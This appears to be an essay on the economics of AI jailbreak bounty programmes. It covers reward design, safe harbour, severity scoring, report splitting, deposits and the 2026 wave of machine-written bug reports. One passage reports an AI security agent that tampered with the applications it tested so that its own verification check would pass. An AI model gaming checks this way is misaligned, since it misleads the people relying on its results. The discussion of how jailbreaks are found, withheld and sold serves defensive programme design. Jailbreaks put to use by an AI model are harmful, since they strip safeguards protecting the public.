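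Finders can publish jailbreaks very soon after a model's release. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* reported that people had already got past the model's restrictions on cyberattacks. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, had publicly posted an alleged bypass. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic denied that the posts showed a real jailbreak.

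The condition that the reward be at least the misuse value can cover these people if we count attention, fun or a sense of public duty as part of that value. But then we can't estimate the value from market prices. The harm doesn't depend on the price either, since a jailbreak posted for free can reach far more people than one offered for $10,000.

### Selling first and reporting later

In both models only the first finder gains anything. Gal-Or and colleagues justify this assumption for software by arguing that an attack usually alerts the company, which then blocks the flaw before other attackers can use it. But a jailbreak can spread to thousands of people before the company reacts, and they can all use it without getting in each other's way. The seller still has it after selling it, and any buyer can pass it on. This makes it hard to charge much for a jailbreak, but it also means that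 a jailbreak with a low price can still be widely misused.

It also gives the finder an option that neither model includes, which is to sell the jailbreak for a while and then report it. Suppose that selling it for two weeks would bring in *S*, and that during those two weeks there is a probability *d* that the finder loses the reward, for example because someone else reports the same jailbreak. Reporting now is worth *V*, and waiting is worth *S* + (1 − *d*)*V*. The finder reports at once only if

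*dV* ≥ *S*.

If waiting two weeks to report a jailbreak carries a 10% chance of losing a $50,000 reward (the 10% is invented), a finder who cares only about money will wait if sales in those two weeks would bring in more than $5,000. If the finder had to choose between selling and reporting, the reward would outweigh any sale worth less than $50,000.

A larger reward encourages finders to report, and so does making delay riskier. Paying only the first person to report a jailbreak makes delay riskier if others are likely to find it. Monitoring can have the same effect. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If the company found from these records that a jailbreak was in wide use before anyone reported it, it could refuse to pay. But that would also deny payment to an honest researcher who discovered the method independently,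 so the company would need some evidence that the person reporting it was involved in the earlier use.

### Safe harbour can protect attackers too

People who test a company's systems without clear permission may be breaking the law, even if they intend to report what they find. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* cites a 2017 case in which the drone maker DJI threatened legal action against a hacker who was trying to report a flaw through its bounty programme. Safe harbour is meant to remove this fear, but the paper finds that offering it can leave a company worse off, even one that benefits from ethical hacking.

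This is because a company often can't tell an ethical test from an attack while it is happening. In the earlier example, suppose that anyone who searches runs a legal risk they would pay $8,000 to avoid. Without safe harbour, they run this risk whether they then report or attack, so it doesn't affect that choice. Someone with a $30,000 misuse value still needs a $30,000 reward to report.

If safe harbour removes the risk only for people who report, reporting gains $8,000 in value relative to misuse, and a reward of $22,000 is enough. The company could then keep its reward at $25,000 and everyone in this group would still report. If safe harbour also removes the risk for attackers, the company still has to pay $30,000, and attacking becomes more attractive than before. For the $25,000 reward to be enough, attackers must still face at least five-eighths of the original risk.

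In the paper's full model, safe harbour always benefits the company if attackers keep nearly all of their legal risk. If they keep much less, safe harbour benefits the company only when its own staff are so poor at finding flaws that it badly needs outside help.

The paper suggests two ways to keep attackers at risk. One is to state clearly what conduct would make a researcher lose protection. Under Meta's terms, for instance, accessing another person's data may disqualify a researcher. A jailbreak programme could apply the same rule to selling a method, sharing it before reporting it or using the model's answers to cause harm.

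Another option is to protect only people who identify themselves. Amazon requires participants to create accounts and include their account details in their test traffic. Anthropic's public security bounty similarly requires researchers to register with a HackerOne email address and label their traffic with their HackerOne name. An attacker can either stay outside the scheme without protection or join it and be traceable. Organisers of private jailbreak programmes already know who all their participants are.

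### Who is protected from a lawsuit or a ban

Most jailbreakers are more likely to lose their account than to be convicted. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* notes that courts have rarely convicted people for researching vulnerabilities, but an AI company can close an account without going to court.

Bans probably deter honest researchers more than criminals, because a researcher who works under their own name may lose access to a tool they need for their job, while a criminal can buy another account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots, along with requests for help evading bans, and Sophos, a security company, has seen sellers offer access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

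*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) calls for protection against both penalties. It asks AI companies to make a legal commitment not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for it. It also suggests letting trusted outside bodies such as universities vouch for researchers. This is a version of the identified-accounts remedy, with the advantage that the company being tested does not choose its own testers.

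Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. The evaluators have to meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure and not deliberately disrupting the service. The commitment concerns evaluators to whom a company has given access, so it may not cover someone who comes across a jailbreak while using an ordinary account.

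Companies' own promises have a similar gap. Anthropic's safe harbour for security researchers, for example, excludes jailbreaks. HackerOne's records have separate fields for a general safe harbour and one for AI testing. In the record for Anthropic's now-closed disclosure programme, the general field is marked and the AI field is blank, though it may be blank only because nobody filled it in.

The gap matters most where there is no reward, as with Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that reporting a jailbreak will get them banned, and that losing the account would cost them $4,000. Reporting then has an expected cost of $200. Someone who wants to help may accept that, but someone indifferent will stay silent, and someone who wants credit can post the jailbreak under a false name. A clear promise not to ban people who report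 in good faith would remove this cost at almost no expense to the company.

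## How can a company pay by severity when each side knows something the other does not?

A company can pay by severity if it bases the reward on tests it runs itself, pays no more for a jailbreak reported in pieces than for the same one reported whole, and lets an outsider check its severity ratings. These measures won't get a finder to report a jailbreak they are withholding entirely unless the company also offers more now than the finder expects to get later.

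### What each side can check

The company can rerun a jailbreak, so a finder gains little by claiming that it works better than it does. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves a similar result for an auction in which sellers offer to supply data and state its price and quality. The buyer checks the quality before paying. If the check is exact, a seller who wins by overstating it does the work and receives nothing.

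The check has to happen where the finder has no control. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes an AI agent that looked for a common type of website flaw in 27 applications. When the agent judged its own work, 45% of the flaws it confirmed were real. An automatic check in a web browser lowered this to 9%, because the agent often tampered with the application to trigger the check. The figure reached 100% only after the developers reset the application before each check, restricted the form of the submitted attack and divided the work into separate roles. For a jailbreak, the simplest equivalent is to run the submitted prompt in a new chat on the company's own account.

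A rerun settles only the first of the facts that matter to the reward.

| Fact | Who knows it first | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the jailbreak works | Finder | Yes, by rerunning it |
| How many other questions it works on | Finder, in part | Yes, by testing more questions |
| Whether several reports share one cause | Finder | Partly, by fixing one and retesting the rest |
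| Whether the finder has other variants | Finder | No |
| How much the answers would help an attacker | Company | Only with expert help |

### Asking for the truth

Because of the revelation principle, a company can consider only rules under which finders report how general their jailbreak is and earn the most by being honest. But the principle assumes that the company will follow the rule it announced. If the company can decide what to pay after seeing the report, finders have reason to reveal less.

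Screening means offering a menu designed so that people with different private information choose different items from it. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (2025) uses a menu to pay people who hunt for cheats in cryptocurrency giveaways. Each contract pairs a reward, *r*, with a required amount of effort, *α*. A hunter of type *j* chooses the contract meant for that type if

*r*ⱼ − *C*ⱼ(*α*ⱼ) ≥ *r*ₖ − *C*ⱼ(*α*ₖ)

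for every other contract *k*, where *C*ⱼ is what the effort costs that type. The participation constraint is that the left-hand side must be at least zero.

A jailbreak programme could offer a basic reward for one working example and a full reward for a report showing that the method works on many questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a basic report earns $5,000 and takes $500 of work, leaving a profit of $4,500. A full report takes $4,000 of work for someone with a general method, but $30,000 for someone with a narrow one, who would have to find several more jailbreaks. Any full reward between $8,500 and $34,500 therefore leads the person with the general method to submit a full report and the person with the narrow method to submit a basic one.

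The range shrinks if the finder with the general method can submit several basic reports. Presenting the method as five narrow jailbreaks would earn $22,500, so the full reward would have to be at least $26,500. Presenting it as ten would earn $45,000, so the full reward would have to be at least $49,000. At that price, the person with a narrow method would also gain by assembling a full report. To make the menu work again, the company would have to cut the basic reward to about $3,400.

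A company can also ask researchers about themselves before they search. Yuta Nakamura, an economist at Yokohama City University, presented a model of this at Keio University in July 2025, in a talk listed in Keio's *Past Seminars* as "Designing Reward Mechanisms for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Verification". In the model, a firm asks outsiders to test a web system, and each of them privately knows their own cost and chance of success. The firm wants the best chance of finding a flaw within its budget. Its rules must be strategy-proof, so that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, and envy-free, so that nobody would prefer someone else's assignment and reward. Under the best such rules, the firm uses each person's report to calculate the lowest reward that person would accept, then uses these minimum rewards to decide how many people to hire and how much to offer them.

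An example with invented figures shows why researchers can do best by reporting honestly under a simple rule of this kind. Three researchers have costs of $2,000, $3,000 and $1,000, and chances of success of 40%, 30% and 5%. Their thresholds, the lowest rewards they would accept for a success, are therefore $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000. The company hires the two with the lowest thresholds and promises each of them $20,000 for a success, the threshold of the researcher left out. Neither can raise that reward by misreporting. The third researcher could be hired by claiming a threshold below $10,000, but the promised reward would then be only $10,000. With a 5% chance of success, that is worth $500 on average, less than the researcher's $1,000 cost.

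Nakamura's grant for this research runs until March 2029, according to *Mechanism design for verification of cyber security vulnerability verification* (2024), an entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants. The rules determine who searches and what they earn for finding a flaw, but do not address a finder who hides how much they have found.

### When provable facts come out on their own

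In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each concluded that almost everyone who can prove a fact will do so, even when they don't have to.

Suppose, for illustration, that a jailbreak can unlock between one and five kinds of forbidden help, with each number equally likely. The finder can prove the number or stay silent, and the company pays $10,000 for each kind it expects the jailbreak to unlock. If every finder stayed silent, the company would expect three kinds and pay $30,000. Finders with four or five would get more by providing proof. The company would then infer that a silent finder has one, two or three and pay $20,000, so finders with three would provide proof too. Silent finders would now have one or two and receive $15,000, so finders with two would provide proof to get $20,000. Only finders with one would have no reason to provide proof. Economists call this process unravelling.

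Proof takes work, however, which can stop the process. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Jovanovic and Verrecchia with showing that people stay silent when their news is not good enough to justify the cost of proving it. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains possible despite a small cost, unless proof would leave someone worse off than if everyone assumed the worst about them. If proof costs $6,000 in the example, a finder with two kinds nets $14,000 by providing it. That is more than the $10,000 the company pays if it takes silence to mean one kind, but less than the $15,000 it pays if it takes silence to mean one or two. Either belief turns out to be correct once finders act on it. If proof costs more than $10,000, this finder always stays silent.

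A finder may also stay silent because they do not know how far their jailbreak extends, a possibility that Dye analysed in 1985. If half of all finders have never checked, the company should pay about $25,700 for a report without proof. Finders who know that their jailbreak unlocks only one or two kinds do better by pretending not to have checked.

A harder problem is that finders may hide variants of a jailbreak. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) observes that unravelling fails when others don't know how much evidence a person has and the person cannot prove that there is no more. A finder can prove that a second jailbreak exists by submitting it, but a finder with only one cannot prove that they aren't withholding another, so the company cannot punish silence without also punishing honest finders.

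Rewards with few levels are another obstacle. Unravelling requires the company to pay a little more for each improvement in what it learns. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies what people can hide when the other side has only a few possible responses, and a bounty that pays either $50,000 or nothing allows only two. Someone whose method works on fifty questions earns no more than if it worked on only the required five, so they may as well keep the other forty-five to themselves.

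Finders also choose how much to learn about their own jailbreaks. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives conditions under which people reveal everything they have secretly chosen to learn, even when they would have hidden some of it if they had known it from the start. This may not help a company much, because a researcher who earns nothing for breadth may never test for it.

### Cutting one jailbreak into five

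Suppose a company pays $50,000 for a jailbreak that gets answers to all five of its questions, and a smaller amount for one that gets an answer to only one. Someone with the full jailbreak could submit it as five separate reports, and would earn more that way if the smaller payment is above $10,000.

The same reasoning applies to splits into two or three reports. The company has to set rewards so that no combination of smaller ones adds up to more than the reward for the whole. One schedule that meets this condition pays $4,000 for one question, $10,000 for two, $18,000 for three, $30,000 for four and $50,000 for all five. A finder who split the full jailbreak into one report covering two questions and another covering three would receive $28,000 instead of $50,000. The schedule still pays researchers whose jailbreaks work on only some of the questions.

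A rising schedule creates the opposite temptation, to combine unrelated narrow jailbreaks and submit them as one. OpenAI's requirement that a single prompt work on every question makes this harder.

*Argus* (2021) sets a stricter condition for a system that pays informers to report pirated copies. The total paid to any group of informers must not rise with the number of submissions, so nobody can profit by reporting the same leak under several names. That rule would be too strict for a jailbreak bounty, because a company wants to hear about a second jailbreak if it is different. The company would do better to deduct earlier part-payments from any later reward for the same method, but this requires it to recognise when two reports use the same method. If fixing one jailbreak also stops others, that is some evidence that they share a cause.

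Part-payments that are low enough to prevent splitting may be too low to compete with a sale. *CrudiTEE* (2024) designs a bounty for a cryptocurrency wallet whose secret key consists of *N* shares. An attacker who has obtained *k* shares could sell them for *V*(*k*), so the bounty has to pay more than that. The proposed reward, before adjustments for timing and budget, is

*V*(*N*)^*ε* · *V*(*k*)^(1−*ε*) + *η*,

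where *ε* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes small finds pay better as it rises, and *η* is a small extra payment.

Suppose a jailbreak that works on one question would sell for $2,000 and the price rises with the square of the number of questions, so one that works on all five would sell for $50,000. With *ε* at one half, the formula pays $10,000 a question plus *η*. Splitting the jailbreak into five reports is then slightly profitable, because the finder collects *η* five times instead of once. With *ε* at three quarters, a one-question report pays about $22,400, and five of them pay about $112,000. A company can safely pay partial finders this much only if it is confident that it can recognise a split.

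### Keeping a second variant back

Suppose someone has two variants of a jailbreak, and either would earn $50,000. They report one and consider saving the other for the company's next round. There is a probability of 0.6 that the fix for the first variant also stops the second. The finder would rather have money now than later, and values the next round's reward at 0.9 times its face value. Waiting is therefore worth

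(1 − 0.6) × 0.9 × $50,000 = $18,000,

and the company has to offer a bonus of at least $18,000 to bring out the second variant now.

The bonus needed depends heavily on how likely the fix is to stop the second variant. If that probability were 0.9, a bonus of $4,500 would be enough, but at 0.2 the company would have to pay $36,000. Competition also lowers the bonus needed. If there is a 25% chance that someone else will report the second variant before the next round, waiting is worth only $13,500.

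The company doesn't need to know who has a second variant, because people without one cannot claim the bonus. But a bonus for any variant would encourage finders to submit trivial rewordings. The company could instead pay only if the second variant still works after the fix for the first. The finder would then collect with probability 0.4, so the bonus would have to be $45,000, and the company's expected cost would still be $18,000. A finder who doubts that the company will test the variant honestly would prefer the certain $18,000.

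People have more reason to wait when they expect the reward to rise. When OpenAI was offering $25,000, someone who expected $50,000 in the next round, and applied the same discount factor of 0.9, would have held back even their first jailbreak unless they saw at least a 44% chance of losing it. The rewards people expect later therefore affect what they report today. Hou, Wang and Zeng (2024) model this effect in *Inter-Temporal Reward Strategies in the Presence of Strategic Ethical Hackers*.

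### The company's power to undergrade

Once the company has read a report, it can work on a fix whether or not it pays. *Economic Motivations for Software Bug Bounties* (Sprague and Wagner, 2018) describes this as a peculiarity of information as a good. A developer cannot judge what the details are worth until it has seen them, and by then it has no incentive to pay for them.

A company's main financial reason to pay for reports is to keep receiving them. Suppose a company saves $50,000 by giving a valid report a failing grade, but loses $200,000 worth of future reports if other researchers find out (both figures are invented). Honest grading is then more profitable only if the chance of their finding out is more than 25%. A non-disclosure agreement covering all communications reduces that chance, so it weakens the company's incentive to grade fairly as well as the researcher's incentive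 to join.

Researchers who expect low grades search less. In the earlier invented example with ten people invited, a $50,000 prize led to a find 48% of the time. If the researchers expect the company to reject three valid reports in ten, the prize is worth $35,000 to them, and the chance of a find drops to 25%. Undergrading can also change what people look for. In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, hackers decide separately how hard to look for severe and minor flaws, based on the bounty for each. If a company often pays the minor rate for severe flaws, hackers have less reason to look for severe ones.

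The direct evidence of undergrading comes mostly from finders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies dispute the severity of findings from FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, even though it tests models for many of them before release. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of very dangerous answers, and received only an automated reply. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may be one reason, since a written record of a serious risk could later help show that the company was negligent. Their experience gives other researchers a reason to expect low grades, although a dispute over severity does not prove that the company was wrong, and both see these disputes from the finder's side.

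In theory, unravelling should restrain the company too. If it could justify a low grade and doesn't, researchers should assume the grade is unjustified. But an honest company may also stay silent, because explaining the errors in a dangerous answer could help someone fix them.

### Tests that leave less to argue about

With a fixed list of questions, finders can check their own work before submitting it, and the company cannot easily dispute a pass. But finders who know the list can adapt a method until it passes, even if it works on few other questions. Without such adaptation, a method that works on 80% of all forbidden questions would succeed on all five questions of a five-question test only 33% of the time, assuming that success on each question is independent of the others.

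The company can measure breadth better by testing a method on questions the finder has not seen. If the method works on 16 of 20, the company can estimate, without relying on the finder's account, that it works on about 80% of such questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. A finder could still submit a deliberately weakened version, so the reward has to rise with the success rate.

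If the finder can't see the questions in advance, they must also trust the company not to choose harder ones after reading the report. The company can address this by giving the list to an independent expert before receiving the report. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would expose any later change without revealing the questions.

Whether a report meets a reproducibility threshold depends partly on luck. Suppose a company applies OpenAI's 50% threshold by testing each agent hijack ten times and requiring at least five successes. A hijack that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of failing, and one that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of passing. A 50% threshold would make less sense for jailbreaks, because a user can try again. Someone with a jailbreak that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts,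 unless the company notices and stops them.

Discretionary awards allow a company to pay for something it did not foresee. OpenAI considers rewards case by case for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Researchers cannot count on such a reward when they decide whether to search, but discretion discourages them less if it can only work in their favour. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks lets graders raise the calculated level but not lower it. A bounty could similarly guarantee a minimum reward by rule and leave only amounts above it to judgement.

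An independent grader avoids the company's conflict of interest. Sprague and Wagner describe a proposal by Kesan and Hayes in which a third party, perhaps the government, would receive reports of severe software flaws, score them and help the two sides agree on a price. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for jailbreaks, with bounties funded by the AI companies. In the meantime, they suggest companies publish their grading criteria and let finders appeal to an outside expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

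A central body would be a target for theft because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, and it would depend on the companies for money. Appeals are a more modest change, since the expert sees only the disputed reports. They can discourage companies from undergrading even if few finders use them.

### Do severity scores measure harm?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws, runs from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how an attacker would reach the flaw, what access they would need, and what they could then read, change or shut down. It does not include how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw, which a separate system, EPSS, estimates. Another system, SSVC, helps organisations decide how urgently to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from all three about scoring jailbreaks. The use of three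 separate systems suggests that a single number should not be expected to represent harm.

0DIN, which buys jailbreaks from the public, does use one number. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score out of 10:

10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × quality).

The first three terms are the shares of AI vendors, models and forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works, and the last is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 if it works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality.

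If 0DIN tested a jailbreak on 31 models from five vendors and it got perfect answers on every subject from just one model, it would score only about 6.5. That score may suit a buyer that serves the whole industry, but the maker of the broken model would rate the jailbreak higher. The formula also weights every subject equally, even though 0DIN's test subjects include both a biological weapon and the text of a Harry Potter novel. In the weapon and drug tests, 0DIN grades an answer's quality by whether it contains expected terms and values, so a high score shows that the answer resembles correct instructions but not that the instructions would work.

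Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale comes closer to measuring harm. It has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Graders first score capability gain, how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0. Otherwise they add up the scores on the scale's four criteria.

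Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for measuring harm but would cause problems for setting rewards. A company that took months to grade a report could pay less because other tools had improved in the meantime. It could avoid this by comparing the model with the tools available on the day the report arrived. The company also chooses which tools to compare against, and because a gain of zero ends the grading, that choice can decide the result.

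Paying by CJS level would also penalise finders who don't publish. Part of the score depends on how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks on this part, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, or that takes months of specialist work to find, gets zero. Finders could therefore raise their grade by publishing first, and the discoveries that took the most work would tend to earn less. Anthropic currently offers no reward for cyber jailbreaks, so no finder loses money this way. A company that did pay by CJS level should leave out the ease-of-access score, or score every jailbreak as if it had leaked.

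Neither 0DIN nor Anthropic offers evidence that jailbreaks with higher scores lead to more misuse. AI companies could look for such evidence in their monitoring records, but the comparison would be difficult because a company that fixes the most severe jailbreaks first will see less misuse of them, even if its scores are accurate.

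## How should a programme handle false, duplicate and machine-written reports?

Checking reports faster usually works better for a company than punishing people who send bad ones. This approach suits jailbreaks because rerunning a prompt automatically costs almost nothing. It is harder to decide whether two reports describe the same jailbreak, and automated search will probably make companies face that decision more often.

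### Why paying only for valid reports still attracts bad ones

A company pays no reward for a false report, but someone still has to read it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report costs the sender $5 to produce and the reward is $50,000. The report is then worth sending if its chance of success is at least 1 in 10,000. If only 1 in 10,000 reports is valid and each takes an hour of staff time worth $200 to check, the company would spend $2 million on checking for every valid report.

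The company could ask for a deposit, *D*, which the sender loses if the company rejects the report. If the report costs *c* to produce and has a probability *p* of earning the reward *V*, it is worth sending when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* ≥ *c*, or *p* ≥ (*c* + *D*) / (*V* + *D*).

With a $500 deposit, a report is worth submitting only if its chance of success is at least 505/50,500, or 1 in 100. If reports succeed at that rate, the company spends $20,000 on checking for each valid one. Someone who is 60% sure of their jailbreak loses only $200 of the deposit on average, compared with an expected reward of $30,000.

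A $500 deposit excludes people who can't spare the money, however good their jailbreak is. It also deters anyone who distrusts the company's grading, because a company that wrongly rejects a report keeps the deposit as well as the reward. The deposit has to be in proportion to the reward. If the reward were $250, a $500 deposit would deter anyone less than 67% sure that their report would be accepted.

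Even for a $50,000 reward, a $500 deposit may be too large. If a valid report is worth $1 million to the company, the company gains on average from reading any report with a better than about 1 in 4,750 chance of being valid, and a $6 deposit would be enough to deter the rest. But reading 4,750 reports at an hour each would take one person more than two years, and a report of a dangerous jailbreak could go unread for much of that time. The case for a large deposit therefore depends on how many reports the staff can review.

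Some platforms return the deposit for an honest mistake. Under the scheme in Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, senders lose their money only for spam, low-effort or machine-generated reports. This is fairer, but it deters less when a bad report is well written. If four out of five bad reports pass for honest mistakes, a $500 deposit costs the sender only $100 on average per bad report, and a report is worth sending if it has about a 1 in 480 chance of earning a bounty.

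### Penalties can cost more than they save

Platforms also penalise bad reports without charging money. HackerOne lowers a researcher's reputation score for a duplicate report, and this can affect which programmes later admit them. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* finds that such penalties can leave a company worse off. It also finds that a company benefits from handling bad reports more efficiently, unless the new system costs too much.

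In the model, researchers who search harder also send more bad reports, and checking those reports leaves staff less time to look for flaws themselves. A penalty for bad reports makes researchers check their findings before sending them, which saves staff time but leaves the researchers less time to search.

In an invented example, outside researchers spend 400 hours searching and send in four real flaws and 40 bad reports. Staff spend two hours rejecting each bad report, or 80 hours in total. A penalty for bad reports leads the researchers to spend a quarter of their time checking, which eliminates the bad reports but cuts the real finds from four to three. If the staff need 200 hours to find a flaw themselves, they can find only 0.4 of a flaw in the 80 hours saved, so the penalty reduces the total number found. If they need only 50 hours, they can find 1.6 flaws in that time, and the total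 rises. Halving the time it takes to reject a bad report would save the staff 40 hours without reducing the outside search.

A penalty is therefore most likely to backfire at a company that relies heavily on outsiders and either gets few bad reports or can reject them easily. Private jailbreak programmes probably get few bad reports because they use small groups of vetted researchers. But a company with skilled testers of its own has less to lose from discouraging outsiders.

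The paper treats duplicates and invalid reports as the same thing, but the difference matters when setting penalties. Researchers can check whether a jailbreak works by running it again, but they can't check whether someone else has already reported it privately. Penalising false reports therefore encourages care, while penalising duplicates mostly punishes bad luck. Some software programmes instead publicly thank people who send duplicates.

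### The flood of 2026

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. By May 2026 its maintainers were receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to Stenberg, in *The pressure*. Stenberg founded the project and still leads its development.

curl had run a bounty since 2019, and researchers had earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in machine-written accounts of flaws that did not exist. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive. Stenberg rejected the idea of charging a fee instead, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

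The maintainers had already tried milder measures, according to the Linux news site LWN. They asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. After three or four honest answers, people stopped admitting that they had, as one would expect when admitting it could only count against them. Banning people did not work well either, because they could open a new account the next day.

Reports dropped off in February. From March they came in at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15–16% were now real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use.

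It is hard to tell how much ending the reward contributed to this improvement, because AI tools were getting better at the same time and curl had moved its reporting to another platform and back. Figures from HackerOne showed that other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had not seen a similar rise in reports, so money can't have been the only cause of curl's trouble. But paid programmes were still receiving many bad reports in March, the month when curl's unpaid one improved. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks that month, and that most were false or of low quality.

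Curl's workload grew even as the reports improved. For every 100 reports that curl received in 2024, it received about 225 in 2025, of which at most 11 were real vulnerabilities. At the spring 2026 rate, the figure was about 450, of which about 70 were real vulnerabilities, leaving about 380 others to assess, compared with about 215 in 2025. Many of these were still useful, since about 43% of all reports in 2026 identified an ordinary bug, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

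curl then took no reports at all in July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) expected a rush of reports when it reopened, with many duplicates among them. Only seven arrived in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, as Stenberg notes in *Daniel's week* (2026). People had little reason to save up reports for a project that paid nothing. A bounty that pays the first person to report would be more likely to get a rush, because everyone would want to be first when it reopened.

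Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help with the checking, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. More than 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be rated below high severity. An AI company could ask for public reports of harmless jailbreaks, but not of the jailbreaks it most wants to hear about.

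Google's programme for open-source software also tried to raise the standard of reports before it paused submissions in October. In March, CSO Online (2026) reported that the programme would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quotes, Google only asks for stronger proof for certain tiers, such as a fix that the software's developers have already accepted. According to Keverenge, Google said many of the automated submissions that led to the pause were invalid.

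In May, GitHub described a sharp increase in reports that showed no real effect on security. Some lacked even a demonstration that the attack works, which is GitHub's most basic requirement. The company has since split its bounty in two, and since July 27 it has paid invited researchers far more than everyone else (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
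| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Duplicates are a newer problem than false reports. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that reports to the Linux security mailing list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He said most were now correct, but two people reported the same bug every day, which had never happened before. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, complaining of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to new Linux documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

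### Judging the sender or judging the report

GitHub allows newcomers up to four reports while they establish a record. This limit works like a deposit, because someone with a thousand machine-written reports has to pick the best four, but it doesn't exclude people who can't afford to pay one. It works only if people can't easily open new accounts, and curl's experience with bans suggests that they can on an open platform.

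A reputation score has the same weakness, and a good score does not guarantee a good report. In December 2023, a sender with a decent reputation on HackerOne sent curl a neat, detailed report of a vulnerability that turned out not to exist. Dismissing it took from the morning to the afternoon. Stenberg says one rejected report lowers a score only slightly.

Admitting researchers by invitation is stricter. To join GitHub's higher-paid group, a researcher must have found one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium or seven low. An advantage over vetting by application is that newcomers can get a place without impressive credentials. But the rule also gives researchers a reason to delay reporting. Someone who has found two critical flaws would earn $20,000 by reporting both at once in the public programme, but at least $40,000 by reporting one, joining the invited group and then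 reporting the other.

Automated checks test the report rather than the reporter, so newcomers and veterans are treated the same. They also make bad reports harder to produce and quicker to reject. For its Chrome and Android programmes, Google now prefers short reports that contain little more than the means to reproduce the flaw, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. About 200 automated jobs test each proposed change to curl's code, and no maintainer has to look at it until the tests pass. curl has no similar checks for security reports, so a maintainer has to read each one.

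Banning machine-written reports would be a poor substitute for checking them. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, and sent a full reproduction that Stenberg called awesome. The scanner also makes mistakes. When curl's maintainers reviewed 45 of its findings, they confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining finding was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

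### What cheap search does to a jailbreak bounty

Automated tools can also make it easier to search for jailbreaks, and attackers can use them as easily as researchers can. Stenberg points out that attackers can find the same software flaws as researchers before anyone has had time to fix them. Which side gains more depends on whether more attackers or more researchers had previously found searching almost worth the effort.

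Suppose, again with invented figures, that a search has a 10% chance of success and costs $1,000 by hand or $100 with an automated tool. A researcher who can claim a $50,000 reward expects to win $5,000 and would search even by hand. An attacker who could make $3,000 from a jailbreak expects only $300 and would search only with the tool, so the tool adds the attacker but no new researcher. If the chance of success were 1%, the researcher would expect $500 and the attacker $30, so the tool would add only the researcher. Cheaper search therefore helps attackers more with easier jailbreaks, and a company has good reason to run such tools itself and find those jailbreaks first.

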